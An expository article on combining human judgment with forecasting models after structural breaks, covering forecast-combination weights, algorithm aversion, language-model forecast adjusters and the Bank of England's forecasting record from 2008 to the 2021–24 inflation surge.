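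Petropoulos and colleagues' finding that planners repeat large errors is less encouraging. They suggest that planners who repeat a large adjustment in the wrong direction may be refusing to accept a step change in sales because they took the first surprise for a passing shock. Those who repeat a large overshoot may be waiting for a step change that never comes. Both habits would make the forecast slower to catch up after a break, even if the software had already adapted.

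Like other models, debiasing rules learn from the past, so they can fail when conditions change. Suppose the coffee shop's planner hears of a coming lockdown and correctly raises the forecast from 100 packets to 300. The rule that shrinks increases to a quarter of their size would cut the forecast to 150. A company that uses such a rule needs a way to suspend it, but optimistic planners will also want to suspend it when their increases are too large.

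Very few studies compare planners' adjustments with the unadjusted baseline forecasts through the spring of 2020, though that period could have helped answer some of these questions. Panic buying upset the computer models that retailers such as Walmart and Kroger relied on, according to Marketplace's *Grocers are scrambling to face another pandemic panic* (2020). Many companies had to revise their forecasting processes and turn to real-time data, Jain reports in *Benchmarking forecast error during Covid-19*. A company's total forecast error is easier to collect, but it does not separate the effect of the adjustments from the error in the baseline.

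The closest evidence is about stock orders rather than forecasts. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* describes research on the 2020 lockdowns by three employees of the online retailer Alibaba and a Chicago academic. They found that an AI system can manage stock better than human buyers in a severe disruption, partly because the buyers overreacted to risk. But orders also depend on the cost of running out, so a buyer who ordered far too much may still have estimated demand reasonably well.

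## How much weight to give the model and the person

A planner whose adjustments make forecasts less accurate on average may still know something useful. A company can use that knowledge by averaging the planner's forecast with the model's, instead of letting the planner override the model. It then has to decide how much weight to give each forecast and whether to change the weights after a structural break. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces most research on combining forecasts to John Bates and Clive Granger, who worked out the best weights for a pair of forecasts in 1969.

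### The best weights before and after a break

Let *E*<sub>M</sub> be the model's mean squared error, *E*<sub>P</sub> the planner's, and *C* the average product of their two errors in the same week. *C* is positive if they tend to miss in the same direction. The weight on the model that makes the combined error smallest is

(*E*<sub>P</sub> − *C*) / (*E*<sub>M</sub> + *E*<sub>P</sub> − 2*C*),

and the planner gets the rest. Bates and Granger assumed that neither forecast was biased, so they used variances. With mean squared errors the formula also holds for biased forecasts, which matters because a break leaves the model wrong in one direction week after week.

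Suppose the coffee model's mean squared error is 100 in normal times and the planner's is 225, which is a typical error of 15 packets. If their errors are independent and the planner's errors average zero, *C* is zero and the model's best weight is 225/325, or 69 per cent. In the first week after the rival shop closes, the old model's mean squared error rises to 325 because its forecast is now 15 packets too low on average. The planner has heard about the closure, so their mean squared error is still 225, and the model's best weight falls to 225/550, or 41 per cent. The table gives the mean squared error for each choice of weights.

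| Weight on the model | No break | First week after the break |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 100 | 325 |
| 69 per cent (best before the break) | 69 | 177 |
| 50 per cent | 81 | 137.5 |
| 41 per cent (best after the break) | 95 | 133 |
| 0 per cent | 225 | 225 |

A company that keeps its old weights after the break has an error of 177. Equal weights give 137.5, almost as good as the new best weights, and the company can use them without noticing the break. Compared with the old weights, their error is 12 points higher in a calm week and 40 points lower in the week of the break. Equal weights are a safe choice when the company can't tell whether a break has happened, because they beat the old weights when the chance of a break is above 23 per cent and the new ones when it is below 76 per cent.

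### Shared errors and shaken judges

Assuming independent errors is generous, because the old model's error of 100 in normal times is all random weekly noise, and the planner can't foresee most of that either. If the planner misses the same noise in full, *C* is 100. The best weight on the model is then 100 per cent before the break, since the planner only adds mistakes, and 36 per cent after it, with an error of 180. Equal weights give 187.5 after the break, still close to the best, but in calm weeks they raise the error from 100 to 131. Equal weights are now better than the model alone only if the chance of a break is above 19 per cent. The independent case fits a planner who knows about some of the noise in advance, such as a café's one-off order for next week.

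A planner who starts from the model's figure may also share its bias. Suppose sales will average 115 packets in the week after the rival closes, the model forecasts 100, and the planner raises that only to 105. If the planner's mean squared error is still 225, *C* is 250 and the formula puts a weight of minus 50 per cent on the model. The best combined forecast is 107.5, which is further from the model's than the planner's own. A negative weight is justified only by a long record of the planner adjusting too little, but averaging works badly when the planner's forecast already shares much of the model's error.

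The break may also make the planner a worse judge. If the model's and the planner's errors are independent, the best weights depend only on the ratio between the sizes of those errors. If the planner's mean squared error grew in the same proportion as the model's, from 225 to 731, the old weight of 69 per cent on the model would still be best. The combined forecast would then have a mean squared error of 225, against 264 with equal weights. Equal weights beat the old ones as long as the planner's typical error after the break stays under about 22 packets. That can't be taken for granted, since Alibaba's buyers overreacted to risk in the 2020 lockdowns.

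### Learning the weights from the record

The errors in the formula usually come from past forecasts. Bates and Granger suggested weighting each forecast by the inverse of its recent squared errors and ignoring the correlation between the forecasts' errors, because it is hard to estimate. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues review later studies, covering more series and more forecasts, which confirmed that combinations that ignore correlations tend to do better than those that try to account for them.

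Weights learned this way lag behind a break, just as the model does. If the company uses the last ten weeks, then one week after the rival closes, the model's average error over that window is 122.5 and its weight has fallen only from 69 to 65 per cent. After four weeks the weight is 54 per cent. By then a sensible company would have repaired the model, and the weight would be too low because it would still reflect errors the model no longer makes.

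Weights estimated from a shorter record react faster but are very noisy. If a model and a planner are equally accurate and their errors are independent, ten weeks of results would give the model an estimated weight between about 25 and 75 per cent nine times in ten. This noise explains much of the forecast combination puzzle, the finding that simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should be better in theory. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

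Most of the evidence in the review is about averaging several models. Averaging helps most when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the outcome, but models fitted to the same data tend to miss on the same side. A planner with outside news is more likely than a second model to miss on the opposite side from the first. However, averaging also reduces the effect of the planner's news. If the planner is right that the discount store will cut sales to 60 packets, averaging that equally with the model's forecast of 100 gives 80, which is 20 too high.

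A company with many past adjustments can instead use software to learn how much weight to give them, as in the debiasing rules described earlier. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, reports a study by Brau and colleagues in which planners adjusted the forecast and a machine then corrected the bias in their adjustments. This beat plain adjustment in the laboratory and in most of the field cases. Van Hove works for a company that helps clients automate supply-chain decisions. As noted earlier, a learned correction also has the weakness that it is based on data from before the break.

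### Half model, half manager

The best-known test of equal weights on people and models is Blattberg and Hoch (1990), *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager*. They compared simple models with managers in five business forecasting situations, and the combination beat both the model alone and the manager alone in all five. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 (16 per cent) over the better of the two. They tested the combination on data not used to fit the weights, which makes the gain more believable. However, R² measures how well forecasts follow the ups and downs in outcomes. A manager whose forecasts are always too high can still score well, and field data suggest that many planners forecast this way.

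In a later field study of 31 experts at four companies, *Expertise, credibility of system forecasts and integration methods in judgmental demand forecasting* (2017) compared letting experts adjust the system's forecasts with a 50–50 average and with "divide-and-conquer", which splits the forecasting task into parts. Adjustment improved on the system's forecasts and on both other methods when the expert knew a lot relative to others and the system's forecasts had little credibility and badly needed correcting.

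A well-informed planner after a break comes close to meeting those conditions, and the formula leads to the same conclusion. With independent errors of 325 for the old model and only 50 for the planner, the model should get 13 per cent of the weight, and a 50–50 average wastes much of what the planner knows. It is hard to know beforehand whether the conditions hold. The more expert people in the study also adjusted more often, and we would need records of their past results to judge whether a given expert was right to do so. With only 31 experts, the finding is no more than a reasonable guide.

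### The weights people choose for themselves

When left to choose, many people give the model a weight of 0 or 100 per cent. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the main version, participants played a business school's admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each real past applicant and forecast that person's performance as a percentile of the class. A statistical model built on the same data also made forecasts.

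Some participants first practiced on 15 applicants and, depending on their group, saw how accurate their own forecasts, the model's, or both had been. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten applicants. Each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar.

The model was more accurate than the people in every study. Yet participants who had seen how it performed had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even when they had just seen it outperform them. The effect also appeared when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake, and compare this to a driver who gives up on a satnav after one bad route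 but dismisses a bad route of their own.

These studies had no structural break, so the model's errors gave no reason to think it had got worse. After a break, a large error may be a warning that it has, and someone prone to drop the model will sometimes do so at the right moment. Even then, dropping it completely is usually too much. In the table above, the planner alone has an error of 225 in the week after the break, compared with 137.5 for an equal average of the planner's and model's forecasts. A planner who drops the model after a snowstorm has that error of 225 every week until they use it again.

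Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. When lay people judged a picture, the popularity of songs and romantic attraction, they moved closer to the same kind of advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

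The two sets of findings are fairly consistent. People are open to an algorithm when the alternative is a stranger's opinion, and less so when it is their own or when they have watched the algorithm fail. Company planners face those less favorable conditions every month and also have a professional's confidence in their own judgment, so algorithm aversion is the more likely problem for them. A member of the public reading a forecast on a website may well trust a model that a break has already made useless.

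*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) showed in three studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. In calm times, letting planners make small changes to the forecast is an easy way to keep them using a good model. A tight limit works poorly in the week the discount store opens, though, because a planner allowed to move the forecast by 5 packets can correct only an eighth of a 40-packet error. The company therefore needs some way to lift the limit for a documented event.

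### Putting the judgment inside the model

A person can also change the model instead of its output. The mildest way is to choose one of its settings. Petropoulos and Spiliotis (2025), in *Judgmental selection of parameters for simple forecasting models*, compared how well people and algorithms set the weight that exponential smoothing puts on the latest error. Judgment could improve accuracy, but people also showed anchoring, relying too much on an initial figure.

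With this kind of intervention, the planner only has to know that the level has moved after a break, not how far or in which direction. If the coffee model corrects 30 per cent of each error, its forecast is still 28 packets too high in the second week after the store opens. Raising the setting to 80 per cent after the first week cuts that error to 8. The planner then needs to lower the setting again, because with stable sales and a noise variance of 100 the high setting has a mean squared error of 167, compared with 118 for the low one. And if snow caused the first bad week, the 80 per cent setting lowers the forecast to 68 after one week of sales at 60, even though the level hasn't moved.

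Philip Hans Franses, an econometrician, proposes a stricter method in an article for Erasmus University Rotterdam. He complains that economists usually publish only the final forecast. When it fails, as many did in the 2008–09 recession, outsiders cannot tell whether the model or the forecaster's adjustment was at fault, so nobody learns much. In his method, a simple model forecasts from the series' own past. A separate factor summarises many outside variables and changes the forecast only when it passes a threshold the forecaster set beforehand, based on the factor's usual variation. He illustrates the method with annual growth in 52 African countries, using growth in the other countries as the outside information for each.

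Anyone can rerun such a forecast and see what the adjustment did. The threshold also blocks the small, habitual changes that did little good in the company data. But the method can't use a fact missing from its list of outside variables, such as the notice about the discount store, so it formalises one useful part of judgment and leaves out the broken-leg cue.

A third method writes the break itself into the model. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, did this for Airbnb, where he works, with data on how far ahead guests book. Each month's bookings are divided into ten shares, from the same month to nine or more months ahead, and in March 2020 the shares moved sharply towards late booking. For a single series like coffee sales, his break term would look like this:

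level in week *t* = old level + *g*<sub>*t*</sub> × size of the shift.

The quantity *g*<sub>*t*</sub> is zero before the break and rises towards one along an S-shaped curve afterwards, so the change can be gradual. With several shares, the term also needs a direction to specify which shares gain and which lose.

The analyst must supply the date of the break, here the end of February 2020, and assume a single, lasting shift in one direction. The model then estimates the shift's size, direction and speed from the data. Katz compared this model with one that had no break term and one that had a sudden step in March 2020. He checked whether the 80 per cent forecast intervals contained the outcome about 80 per cent of the time, and measured the average distance between the forecast and actual shares. The second dataset records how long guests stayed. All the forecasts are for one month ahead.

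| Model | Booking times: outcomes inside the interval | Booking times: forecast error | Stay lengths: outcomes inside the interval | Stay lengths: forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break term | 53.6% | 1.209 | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| Sudden step | 66.1% | 0.932 | 83.0% | 0.212 |
| Gradual shift | 79.6% | 0.921 | 85.7% | 0.247 |

For booking times, forecasts from the model without a break term were badly overconfident, while the gradual model's uncertainty estimates were almost exactly right. The gradual model's central forecasts were hardly better than those of the simple step model, and six months ahead they were worse. For stay lengths, the gradual model's advantage disappeared. Stays of four weeks or more had jumped in mid-2020 and then partly fallen back, which a one-way shift can't represent.

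The tests also began in July 2020, when everyone knew the date of the break and the model had at least four months of data from after it. The human contribution was therefore small and easy, and we cannot tell from the results how the method would have done in March. The remaining judgment, whether the change would last, was partly wrong for stay lengths.

### Language models that do the adjusting

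Language models now also do the planner's job of adjusting a baseline forecast for outside information. *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes a system in which a model pretrained on many time series makes a baseline forecast from the past of the series alone. A language model then reads outside information, such as the weather or a promotion, and labels the expected effect of each item on a five-step scale from strongly downward to strongly upward. It turns the labels into numbers only afterwards. Once the outcome is known, the language model writes four alternative sets of labels, checks which would have led to the best adjustment, and stores that set for later use if it beats the baseline.

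JudgeCast had the lowest error of all the methods tested on seven datasets of electricity prices, electricity demand and shop sales. On average, its mean squared error was 16.7 per cent lower than the strongest rival's, and its mean absolute error was 6.5 per cent lower. It cut mean squared error by 6 to 29 per cent compared with its own baseline, an improvement few company planners could match.

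Much of the improvement came from the stored experience. Without it, the language model's adjustments made the forecasts of Austrian electricity demand 16 per cent worse than the unadjusted baseline. When the system simply kept the original decisions that had happened to help, its error on shop sales was 59 per cent above the baseline. It did better only when it worked out afterwards what it should have concluded, a step that planners seem to skip when they repeat a large adjustment after a big loss.

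Kwon and colleagues also looked at cases on one American electricity market where the system failed, and sorted them into three kinds:

- It moved the forecast in the wrong direction, mostly when the outside information was only slightly unusual and similar past cases disagreed.
- It changed a forecast that was already nearly right.
- It kept adjusting one way when the error in the baseline reversed partway through the forecast period.

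A planner's record would show much the same list. The last kind is the forgotten adjustment from the coffee example in miniature.

A simpler alternative is to give the outside information directly to the forecasting model. In two electricity markets, this was clearly more accurate than JudgeCast when the information was correct. When the researchers shifted one input by 12 hours, so that it no longer matched the time of day, JudgeCast was more accurate because its performance fell much less. That is encouraging for use after a break, when inputs often no longer relate to outcomes as they did before. But all seven main datasets end by 2019 and contain no upheaval like the pandemic. In a smaller test on British COVID-19 figures, JudgeCast's mean squared error was 7 per cent lower than the baseline's. However, the language model had been trained on text written after the pandemic, which may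 have given it information about roughly how the pandemic went.

The agent in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* keeps a fuller record of its revisions than planners usually do. It can't overwrite the baseline, which stays next to the revised forecast. For each revision it must state the event, the dates, the evidence and a confidence level, from 0.3 when it has only the user's claim to 0.9 when two strong pieces of evidence agree.

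The test case was daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route. The baseline forecast did not account for the 2026 Spring Festival, and the agent cut its mean absolute error over the holiday by 88 per cent by copying sales from the same days of the previous year's festival. Goodwin and Fildes had found people doing the same with past promotions, and the agent's copying is risky for the same reason. In a separate run a month earlier, the agent first scaled the old figures to the current level of sales, and its error over the same nine days was lower, 89 against 102. When the agent could consult notes on its own earlier mistakes, it did slightly worse in one test week and much better in the next, but two weeks are too few to judge whether the notes help.

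A festival comes back every year, so the agent had earlier cases to copy. For a discount store or the first weeks of a pandemic, there may be none to retrieve. The agent would still have to write down its evidence and confidence, so a manager could see how little evidence there was before the forecast went out.

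## Economic forecasters in 2008, the pandemic and the inflation surge

Economic forecasters have faced three breaks with no recent precedent since 2008: the financial crisis, the pandemic and the inflation surge that began in 2021. The Bank of England provides the best evidence of how they coped, because it published forecasts every quarter throughout and its staff have since compared them with the output of unadjusted models. In 2023 it also asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

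### How a central bank makes a forecast

Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, writes that no central bank relies on models alone, and that human judgment is sometimes dominant. By talking to businesses and reading the news, people learn things their models leave out. The six other central banks he studied also mixed models with a good deal of judgment. At the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, the staff make the forecast with little or no input from policymakers. At the Bank of England, the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee, who set interest rates, played a large part in making it.

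When Bernanke watched the process in late 2023, staff began each round by updating the previous quarter's forecast for new data. They took the first two quarters from statistical models and the latest surveys. For later quarters, they used a suite of smaller models and combined the results using COMPASS, a model of how households and firms respond to one another. Staff and committee members then added their own judgments, usually on top of those from earlier rounds. For example, they judged at the time that high inflation would push up wages by more, and for longer, than the models implied.

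COMPASS assumes that people always expect inflation to be 2 per cent in the long run, the Bank's target. Its forecasts therefore return to 2 per cent, and Bernanke found that they did so too fast. The coffee model's forecasts went back towards 100 packets for a similar reason.

By convention, the published forecast also takes future interest rates from financial markets, taxes and spending from announced government policy, and energy prices from futures markets, even if the committee expects something else. An error may therefore come from one of these conventions rather than from the models or the committee's judgment.

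### Measuring what judgment adds

Economists seldom publish their baseline forecasts, so researchers usually have to construct a substitute.

Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, studied forecasts of American growth that economists sent to Bloomberg between 2000 and 2022. He took the median forecast as the baseline and treated each economist's distance from it as judgment. On this measure, judgment improved accuracy for fewer than a third of the economists. Judgment also persisted, in that an economist who was above the median for the first official estimate of a quarter's growth tended to be above it for the next two.

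The test is hard to pass because the median already contains everybody's judgment and cancels many individual errors. Even a well-informed economist could easily do worse than the median. Pedersen calls the common baseline a strong assumption. His economists were also estimating growth in a quarter that had already ended, so they had no coming shock to anticipate, and the result is more relevant to habitual adjustment than to breaks.

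Forecasters' adjustments look better in studies that had the actual model forecasts for comparison. According to Pedersen, Stephen McNees in 1990 and Michael Clements in 1995 obtained unpublished model forecasts from the United States and Britain. Both found that adjustment tended to improve accuracy, though McNees also found that forecasters adjusted too much.

Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021), in *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?*, studied forecasts of British growth and inflation. A density forecast gives a probability for every possible outcome, and they defined judgment as the difference between the professionals' probabilities and those from statistical models. They could then test separately the professionals' judgments about the central figure, the amount of uncertainty and the balance of risks. Some but not all of these judgments improved the forecasts. Judgments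 about the central figure tended to help at short horizons and, according to Pedersen, when uncertainty was high.

### After the financial crisis

Uncertainty was high during the 2008 financial crisis, so Galvão and colleagues' result suggests that judgment was useful then. It had large errors to correct. Hendry and the economist John Muellbauer write in the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* that the Bank's central model failed badly in the crisis. COMPASS replaced that model in 2011, but the Bank's own research later found that COMPASS would have done badly too.

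Forecasters were much slower to accept that the crisis had changed the longer-run trend. For about a decade, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the British government's official forecasts, expected productivity growth to recover and repeatedly overestimated it. Hendry and Muellbauer report that altering a similar model so that it did not return to the old average would have cut the root mean squared error by 75 per cent in the decade from 2010.

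The Bank of England had a milder form of the same problem. Its two-year-ahead forecasts in 2015–19 were on average 0.8 points too high for both wage growth and unemployment, according to its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). No war or pandemic could explain these errors, which were consistently in the same direction, and a 2015 review had already pointed out the bias in the unemployment forecasts.

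### What people knew in 2020

The Bank estimates COMPASS on data that start in 1987 and include nothing like a national lockdown. Britain's output fell by as much as 28 per cent over twelve months and then rose by as much as 25 per cent. Unemployment and wages moved little, because the government's furlough scheme paid the wages of people who had no work to do. The usual links between output, jobs and pay stopped holding because of this scheme, which no model included.

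During the pandemic, staff at many central banks talked to epidemiologists, and the news reported when shops would close. This information greatly improved estimates of current conditions. Over 2015–25, three unadjusted models would have had root mean squared errors about three times as large as the Bank of England's for growth in the year to the current quarter. The Bank credits its staff's judgment during the pandemic for this advantage, though some of it comes from fresher data.

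Human judgment did not predict the pandemic itself. For the five quarters from the start of 2020, the Bank's year-ahead growth forecasts had a root mean squared error of 12.95 points, compared with 12.85 for the average of outside forecasters.

The Bank and outside forecasters did differ over the recovery. Bernanke's charts show that, for one quarter of 2021, the Bank was about 10 points too optimistic a year ahead and outside forecasters were on average about 10 points too pessimistic, because they disagreed about how soon the country would reopen. A simple average of the two forecasts would have been nearly right.

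The Bank's convention was to follow announced policy, so its February 2021 unemployment forecast assumed that the furlough scheme would end on schedule, although people widely expected the government to renew it. The government did so shortly afterwards, and unemployment came out well below the forecast. The renewal was close to a broken-leg cue, but the committee, which had heard about the likely renewal, left it out of the forecast because of the convention. Partly for this reason, an autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own recent values, had less than a third of the Bank's error for current unemployment over 2015–25.

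### The inflation surge

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that British inflation would peak at 4 per cent at the end of that year and return gradually to 2 per cent by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 10.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2022, which was 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter.

The Bank's staff later fed the actual energy prices into a model and found that they explained about half of that gap. Other world prices explained most of the rest. In August 2021, futures markets had implied gas prices 77 per cent lower than those of a year later. Russia invaded Ukraine six months after the forecast, and a committee of economists could not reasonably have been expected to allow for that.

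The errors after the peak are harder to explain. From August 2021 onwards, the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts were on average nearly 2 points too low for inflation and nearly 3 points too low for wage growth. Energy prices cannot explain this, because from late 2021 they turned out lower than the Bank had assumed two years ahead. Interest rates cannot explain it either, because higher rates hold inflation down, and the Bank raised its rate by 5.15 points when markets in August 2021 had implied a rise of 0.45. So the Bank's view of how inflation would behave was, if anything, more wrong than the raw errors suggest.

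Part of the explanation is that high prices led workers to ask for more pay, which raised prices again. The committee used judgment to adjust its forecasts for this, and the staff report that these adjustments reduced the errors on average. But the committee did not say until August 2023, ten months after inflation peaked, that the effects would fade more slowly than they had built up.

Within about a year of treating inflation as more temporary than it was, the Bank made the opposite mistake with gas prices. In August 2022 it assumed, by convention, that they would stay very high, but they fell quickly. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, notes that the Bank's forecast of inflation for the last quarter of 2022, made one quarter earlier, was 13.1 per cent, while the actual rate was 10.8 per cent. The government had meanwhile capped household energy prices, which probably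 explains much of that miss. The long recession the Bank forecast in late 2022 did not happen, partly because energy became cheaper.

Forecasters facing the 2022 inflation surge had an earlier case to study from about fifty years before. Hendry and Muellbauer point out that in 1974 commodity prices rose by 130 per cent and British inflation was 16 per cent, whereas in 2022 energy prices rose by 170 per cent and inflation was 9 per cent on the same broad measure of prices. A forecaster who discards old data to adapt faster loses such cases. But using the 1974 case also required judgment, because energy's role in the British economy was about 50 per cent larger in 1973. Their own model, built on a century and a half of data, captured 2022 well but forecast too much inflation for 2023. They had assumed that wage rises would offset 80 per cent of the previous year's price rises, but they offset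 only 60 per cent.

### Small steps and old judgments

Bernanke thinks two of the Bank's habits may have hidden changes in the economy. One is what he calls incrementalism, making small changes to the last forecast. Suppose the underlying rate of inflation jumps from 2 to 8 per cent and the committee closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap each quarter. After four revisions, the forecast is still 1.4 points too low, and nobody has had to decide whether something fundamental has changed.

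The other habit is adjusting a model's forecasts by judgment year after year without repairing the model. Suppose the coffee software discards low weeks as outliers, so it keeps forecasting 100 packets after the discount store opens. A planner who subtracts 40 every week will have small errors, so no one will have a reason to check the software, and the forecast will go back to 100 if the planner leaves.

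Bernanke had no measurements of how much either habit harmed the forecasts, and he grants that adjusting a forecast gradually is usually sensible. A committee whose figures move financial markets has good reason to avoid abrupt changes. The Bank's later tests give some support to the criticism. If forecasters take in news fully, one revision should not help predict the next. For growth and unemployment in 2015–25, past revisions clearly predicted later ones. For inflation, where the criticism matters most, the evidence was weak, with a 7 per cent probability that chance alone would produce a pattern as strong. The tests also cannot show whether the revisions were too small or in the wrong direction, and a single surge dominates the inflation data.

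Other forecasters made errors about as large as the Bank's. From April 2021 to September 2023, the Bank's year-ahead inflation forecasts had a root mean squared error of 4.60 points, against 4.67 for the average of outside forecasters, 4.99 for the European Central Bank and 5.01 for Sweden's central bank. The correlation between the errors of the Bank and the outside forecasters was 0.97 over the period from 2015. Their errors were so similar that consulting more outside forecasters would not have helped.

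American professional forecasters did badly as inflation rose and very well as it fell. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) compares the median forecast in the American Survey of Professional Forecasters with a neural network that estimates the trend in inflation. In the six surveys from early 2021 to mid-2022, the professionals' forecasts for the following year were on average 3.9 percentage points too low. Their root mean squared error was 4.29 points, about twice the network's. In the next six surveys it was 0.51, against more than 2 for the network. The forecasters may have recognised the turn from what they knew about supply chains and interest rates, but someone who had expected all along that inflation would soon return to normal would have much the same record.

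### Could a run of errors have given the warning?

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, attribute some of the failure to unpredictable shocks and the rest to slow reactions. They argue that forecasters can use the run of growing, same-sign errors that signals a change of trend to estimate the new trend, and that this would have improved considerably on the Bank's projections. In a 2025 column, *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation*, they recommend moving quickly from intercept corrections to a "broken trend", a line whose slope changes at the date of the break.

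An invented example shows why it helps to estimate the new slope. Inflation has been 2 per cent for years, then rises by a percentage point a quarter to 7 per cent and falls at the same rate. The old model always forecasts 2 per cent. Intercept correction adds the model's last error to its next forecast. The broken-trend rule does the same after one miss, but after two misses in the same direction it draws a new line through the latest figures.

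| Quarter | Inflation | Old model | Old model plus last error | Broken trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean absolute error | | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Most of the gain comes from the simple correction. The new slope removes the remaining one-quarter lag while the trend lasts, but does worse than the correction for two quarters after the peak. Castle describes a similar pattern for the real method in an article by INET Oxford, the research institute where she works. She says its forecasts are very accurate except immediately after each shift that the model does not include. Inflation between 2021 and 2024 had several such shifts.

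The example makes the method look better than it is. Interest rates take a year or more to work, so the committee cares most about longer horizons. Just after quarter 5, the broken trend forecasts inflation of 11 per cent a year later. If inflation keeps falling by a point a quarter, it will be 3 per cent, and the old model's forecast of 2 per cent will be the closest of the three. Just after quarter 2, though, the broken trend would have been more accurate a year ahead than the old model, so the longer horizon makes the method less accurate mainly near a peak.

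The example also has no noise. With independent errors, three in a row will have the same sign and grow in size one time in 24. Without a rule that the errors must also be large, that means one or two false alarms a decade for each variable.

The run of errors that Castle and colleagues want to use as a warning would have been easier to see in an unadjusted model than in the Bank's published forecasts. In Coroneo's figures for 2019–23, the correlation between successive one-quarter-ahead errors was 0.35 for the published forecasts and 0.63 for an autoregression. The Bank's staff adjust the near-term forecast to fit the latest data each quarter, which makes it more accurate but also breaks up the run of errors.

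### Would anyone have chosen it in 2020?

Castle and colleagues published their method for this episode when they already knew that inflation had risen steeply for more than a year and then fallen. A fairer test is which method a forecaster would have chosen beforehand from the record, and Coroneo's evaluation gives a good idea of that. She compared the Bank's inflation forecasts with a no-change forecast and an autoregression. The figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

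| Quarters ahead | Bank, 2014–18 | No change, 2014–18 | Autoregression, 2014–18 | Bank, 2019–23 | No change, 2019–23 | Autoregression, 2019–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.34 | 3.06 | 3.57 | 3.04 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 2.23 | 1.35 | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

Anyone choosing a forecasting method by its recent accuracy at the end of 2018 would have kept the Bank's. Three years ahead, the no-change forecast, which follows the data most closely, had an error two and a half times as large. The Bank's long-range forecasts stayed close to 2 per cent, and inflation kept returning to that level. A rule that projected every run of errors forward would have seemed likely to make the forecasts less accurate.

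The case for an adaptive device in 2020 therefore had to rest on principle, as insurance against a break that the recent record did not contain. There were grounds for it. Clements and Hendry had explained in 1998 why models that return to an old average fail after a shift, and the productivity forecasts had been failing in this way for ten years. The Bank could easily have run a simple adaptive forecast beside its own and asked each quarter why the two differed. It is much less likely that anyone would have picked this particular broken-trend rule, or trusted it over the committee in mid-2021.

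The second half of the table shows that the Bank's own method kept its large advantage one quarter ahead through the surge. At twelve quarters it still beat the no-change forecast but had lost its advantage over the autoregression. *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR* (2025) found a similar pattern over shorter horizons when comparing the Bank with a family of network models. The Bank was much more accurate one to three months ahead, but several of the models matched or beat it at four to six months. All of the network models missed the rise in mid-2021.

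The samples are small, with only 20 quarters in each half of Coroneo's data. At twelve quarters ahead, the correlation between one error and the next was 0.94 in the second half, so those 20 errors amount to little more than one episode. The gap between 3.06 and 2.93 means nothing by itself. Her results for 2019–23 also depended on how she scored the errors. With absolute errors, the Bank's forecasts were significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast at every horizon and more accurate than the autoregression up to a year ahead, but other ways of scoring gave less clear results.

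The long-range forecasts stay near the target for several reasons. COMPASS has the target built in, and the committee sets interest rates to reach it. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) suggests that the Bank might also fear losing credibility if it admitted that it was unlikely to get inflation back to 2 per cent within two years. The Bank of Korea's forecasts seem to lean toward the target too. According to *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025), they tended to be too high when inflation was below the target and too low when it was above. Tourism Australia's panels may have confused a target with a forecast by accident, whereas a central bank may publish reassuring forecasts as part of its job. If so, its long-range forecasts are poor evidence of what its economists expected.

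### Where the adjustments paid

The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* comes closest to measuring forecast value added. Bank staff ran COMPASS without judgments, using the data available at each date from 2015 to 2025, and divided the model's root mean squared error by that of the published forecast. A ratio above 1 means the published forecast was more accurate.

| Error of COMPASS alone relative to the Bank's forecast | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
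|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Growth | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

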